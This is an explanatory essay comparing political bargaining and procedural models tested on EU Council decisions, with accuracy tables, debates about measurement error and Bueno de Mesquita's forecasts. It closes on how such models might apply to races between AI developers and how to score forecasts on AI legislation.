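Researchers rarely compare several political models on the same decisions. The best-known exception is *The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König. In its closing chapter, *Evidence with insight*, Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006) call the book the largest attempt they know of to test competing decision-making models.

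*Outcomes of collective decisions with externalities predicted* (Dijkstra, Van Assen and Stokman, 2008) describes the data, which cover 66 European Commission proposals that the Council discussed in 1999 and 2000. These contained 162 controversial issues with known outcomes. In interviews, 125 experts placed the actors on a scale from 0 to 100 for each issue and estimated how much each actor cared about it. The 17 actors were the 15 member states of the time, the Commission and the European Parliament. The main error measure was the average distance between a model's prediction and the actual outcome.

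The book's most successful model, the compromise model, predicts the weighted average of the outcomes the actors want. Each actor's weight is its power multiplied by how much it cares about the issue. If three states want 0, 60 and 100, and their weights are 5, 10 and 5, the model predicts (0 × 5 + 60 × 10 + 100 × 5)/20 = 55.

Procedural models instead base their predictions on who can propose, amend and block policies. If the current policy in this example is 0 and any change needs unanimity, the first state blocks every change, so a procedural model predicts 0. If the states settle on 70, the compromise model is off by 15 and the procedural model by 70.

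Dijkstra and colleagues report the correlation between each model's predictions and the outcomes. A correlation of 1 would mean that outcomes rose exactly in line with the predictions, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Model | What it emphasises | Issues | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Power and how much each actor cares | 162 | 0.47 |
| Coalition | Bargaining within coalitions | 162 | 0.44 |
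| Position exchange | Deals between pairs of actors | 137 | 0.43 |
| Domestic constraints | Politics inside member states | 162 | 0.38 |
| Bueno de Mesquita's | Challenges and threats | 162 | 0.35 |
| Tsebelis's | Formal rules | 113 | 0.31 |
| Steunenberg and Selck's | Formal rules | 107 | 0.24 |

The models do not all cover the same issues, so small differences in the table mean little. But Schneider and colleagues reach the same general conclusion that bargaining models did best and purely procedural models did worst. They also found that the plain average of the actors' positions often did better than models with a stronger theoretical basis.

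Even the best model was far from precise, with an average error of 23.7 points on a 100-point scale across the 148 issues in Dijkstra and colleagues' main comparison. Someone who always guessed 50 would have been off by 50 on each of the 32 issues with only two possible outcomes. If the outcomes of the other issues had been spread evenly over the scale, that person's average error across all 148 would have been about 30.

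### What the European test shows about adding actors

Whether adding actors improves the model depends on which actors are added. Schneider and colleagues report that forecasts improved when models included the Commission and Parliament as well as the member states. But the model that included politics inside the member states did worse than the compromise model, which treats each state as one actor. *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, which compared bargaining models on 66 EU decisions, also found that domestic constraints were not a particularly important source of bargaining power.

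The Commission and Parliament were single actors throughout. The experts thought only the Council needed dividing into its members, and Schneider and colleagues left the effect of this assumption to later research. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether a modeller should divide an organisation such as an AI developer.

Applying the compromise model to an AI race would also be risky. Schneider and colleagues attribute its success largely to the EU's norm of seeking unanimous agreement even when a majority could win. Alliances there shift from issue to issue, so a state that gives way today can expect help later. Rival AI powers have much less reason to expect such favours. The researchers also studied only proposals that produced a decision, not those that the Commission withdrew or that were still undecided, and failed negotiations may be the most important cases in an AI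 race.

Researchers also dispute whether the test was fair to procedural models. Slapin argues in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* that imprecise data favour models that average the players' positions. Suppose one player wants 30, another wants 90 and can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the current policy is 0. The first player accepts anything up to 60, so 60 is the correct procedural prediction. If the analyst mistakenly puts the first player at 38, the procedural prediction rises by 16, to 76, while the average of the two positions rises by only 4.

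Slapin simulated 150 issues, made the procedural model true for them by design, and added random errors to the data. When a typical error was 4 points on the 100-point scale, a statistical comparison favoured the true model in 77% of the simulations. When a typical error was 8 points, that share fell below 2%.

*Testing models of legislative decision making with measurement error* replies that Slapin's result depends on an unrealistic assumption about how the actors' preferences are distributed. It finds that, with more realistic distributions, a procedural model that is true makes the most accurate predictions even when the data contain large errors. An analyst of AI politics can run the same check by simulating data in which the model with factions is true, adding plausible errors, and seeing whether the test identifies that model.

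Good data on actors' preferences may matter more than getting the decision procedure exactly right. Junge and Koenig (2007) found in simulations that errors about preferences damage a model's predictions more than errors about the decision process. An analyst should therefore try to measure each faction's C before arguing over who moves first in a race model.

Dijkstra and colleagues' own model shows why the choice of issues to score matters. In their preferred version, actors avoid trades that hurt others on their own side. Its average error of 23.35 was not significantly different from the compromise model's 23.70, but the two models made different predictions on only 65 of the 148 issues. On those 65, adding the new model's predictions to the compromise model's explained another 10% of the variation in outcomes. But Dijkstra and colleagues designed their model partly in response to earlier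 results from the same decisions, so it still needs to be tested on new decisions.

### Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts

Bueno de Mesquita's group-decision model uses similar data on each participant's position, power and degree of concern. Each participant estimates whether challenging another would move the decision closer to what it wants, and those that expect to lose may change their positions. The process repeats over several rounds, and the final positions determine the forecast.

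Bueno de Mesquita has often cited an accuracy rate of about 90% for his model. The main support comes from Stanley Feder, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, which began using a version of the model called Policon in 1982. Feder reported that the model and the agency's own analysts were both right about 90% of the time, but that the model's forecasts were more specific. So the 90% figure alone doesn't show that the model improved on the experts who supplied its data. James Lee Ray and Bruce Russett judged the model's record favourably in 1996, though they relied partly on Feder's account.

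Outsiders cannot check forecasts that are secret or belong to private clients. To judge an accuracy rate, they also need to know how hard the questions were. If governments kept their existing policy in 85 of 100 cases, someone who always predicted no change would be right 85% of the time.

Public forecasts can be hard to score too. In a talk in February 2009, Bueno de Mesquita predicted that Iran would make enough weapons-grade nuclear fuel to show that it could, but would not build a bomb. Over the next few years, Iran neither built a bomb nor enriched uranium to weapons grade. Whether the forecast succeeded depends on which part one scores, so the forecaster should settle that beforehand.

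In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (2011), Jason Scholz, Gregory Calbert and Glen Smith reconstructed the model from his publications and questioned parts of the reasoning behind it.

Bueno de Mesquita's model did at least as well as the compromise model in a small study of EU decisions that he published with Stokman in 1994, but it did much worse in the larger study. Schneider and colleagues conclude that its earlier result was lucky. They also suggest that a model built around threats is a poor fit for a setting where members try to avoid using threats.

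Bueno de Mesquita raised objections in a commentary, *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles*, asking whether the data matched the concepts in each theory equally well and whether the models differed in treating issues as part of a repeated game. In 2011 he reported that a new version of his model beat its competitors in most tests on EU data. But the outcomes were already public when he ran the tests, so the result is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance. His approach might do better in an AI race, where threats are more common, but its record in the EU does not show that it would.

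### Comparing the methods

The next table compares the simplest useful version of each method. "Extra values" are numbers the analyst must choose after fixing the actors' preferences and the formal rules. A method counts as solvable by hand if a person can work out a case with two states that have three factions each.

Readiness for AI races is a score from 0 to 3, with one point for each condition that the method meets:

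- **Data:** an outsider can get most of the necessary information from public records before the decision.
- **Use:** researchers have already applied the method to relations within or between AI organisations.
- **Tests:** evidence from other fields supports a main prediction, at least in circumstances that an analyst can recognise beforehand.

| Method | Data needed | Extra values | Solvable by hand? | Readiness |
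|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy as a filter | Who compares which options | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Veto players | Who must consent, existing policy | 0 | Yes | 3 |
| Coalition bargaining | Voting rule, who can propose | 1, the cost of delay | Yes, for one issue | 2: data, tests |
| Delegation | What each principal can observe | 3 per link, for effort and its effects | Yes | 1: use |
| Common agency | Each principal's offers and threats | 1 for the agent, 1 per principal | Yes, for a few options | 0 |
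| Two-level games | Ratification rules, ratifiers' demands | 1, the chance of rejection | Yes | 1: data |
| Nested games | Elections, polls, party rules | 2 per arena | Yes | 1: data |
| Cross-border hawks and doves | Who may govern in both states | 2 per state | Small cases | 0 |
| Aspiration levels | Internal targets, rivals' scores | 3 | Yes | 1: tests |
| Agent-based simulation | How influence changes over time | 3 or more | Only very small cases | 0 |

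Some of these scores are close calls. Veto-player theory gets its point for tests only because of the results for minimal winning cabinets. Its score of 0 for extra values is correct only if the analyst identifies the veto players before seeing the outcome. Simulation gets no point for use because the published AI race simulations model each developer as a single unit.

### Making forecasts about AI that others can score

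Roussel and colleagues' race model and Abraham and colleagues' model both give conditions under which countries race or pause. To score a model's forecasts, a reader needs more specific predictions, each with an event, a deadline and a probability. If the model has several internal actors, the reader also needs a record of who those actors are and what they want.

Representative Trahan's plan to set federal AI rules while keeping stricter state laws would be a suitable case. A model that treats the new Democratic majority in Congress as one player predicts that the Senate will pass the plan. Krehbiel's model predicts that it will fail unless at least four Republican senators vote to end debate. An analyst could use statements made before the new Congress meets to estimate how many would.

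Suppose the analyst finds only two. The single-player model might then give an 80% chance that the Senate passes the plan by the end of 2027, and Krehbiel's model 15%. Their Brier scores would be 0.64 and 0.02 if the Senate doesn't pass it, and 0.04 and 0.72 if it does. One bill would not settle which model is better, so the analyst would need to make similar forecasts for other AI bills and count those on which the models disagree.
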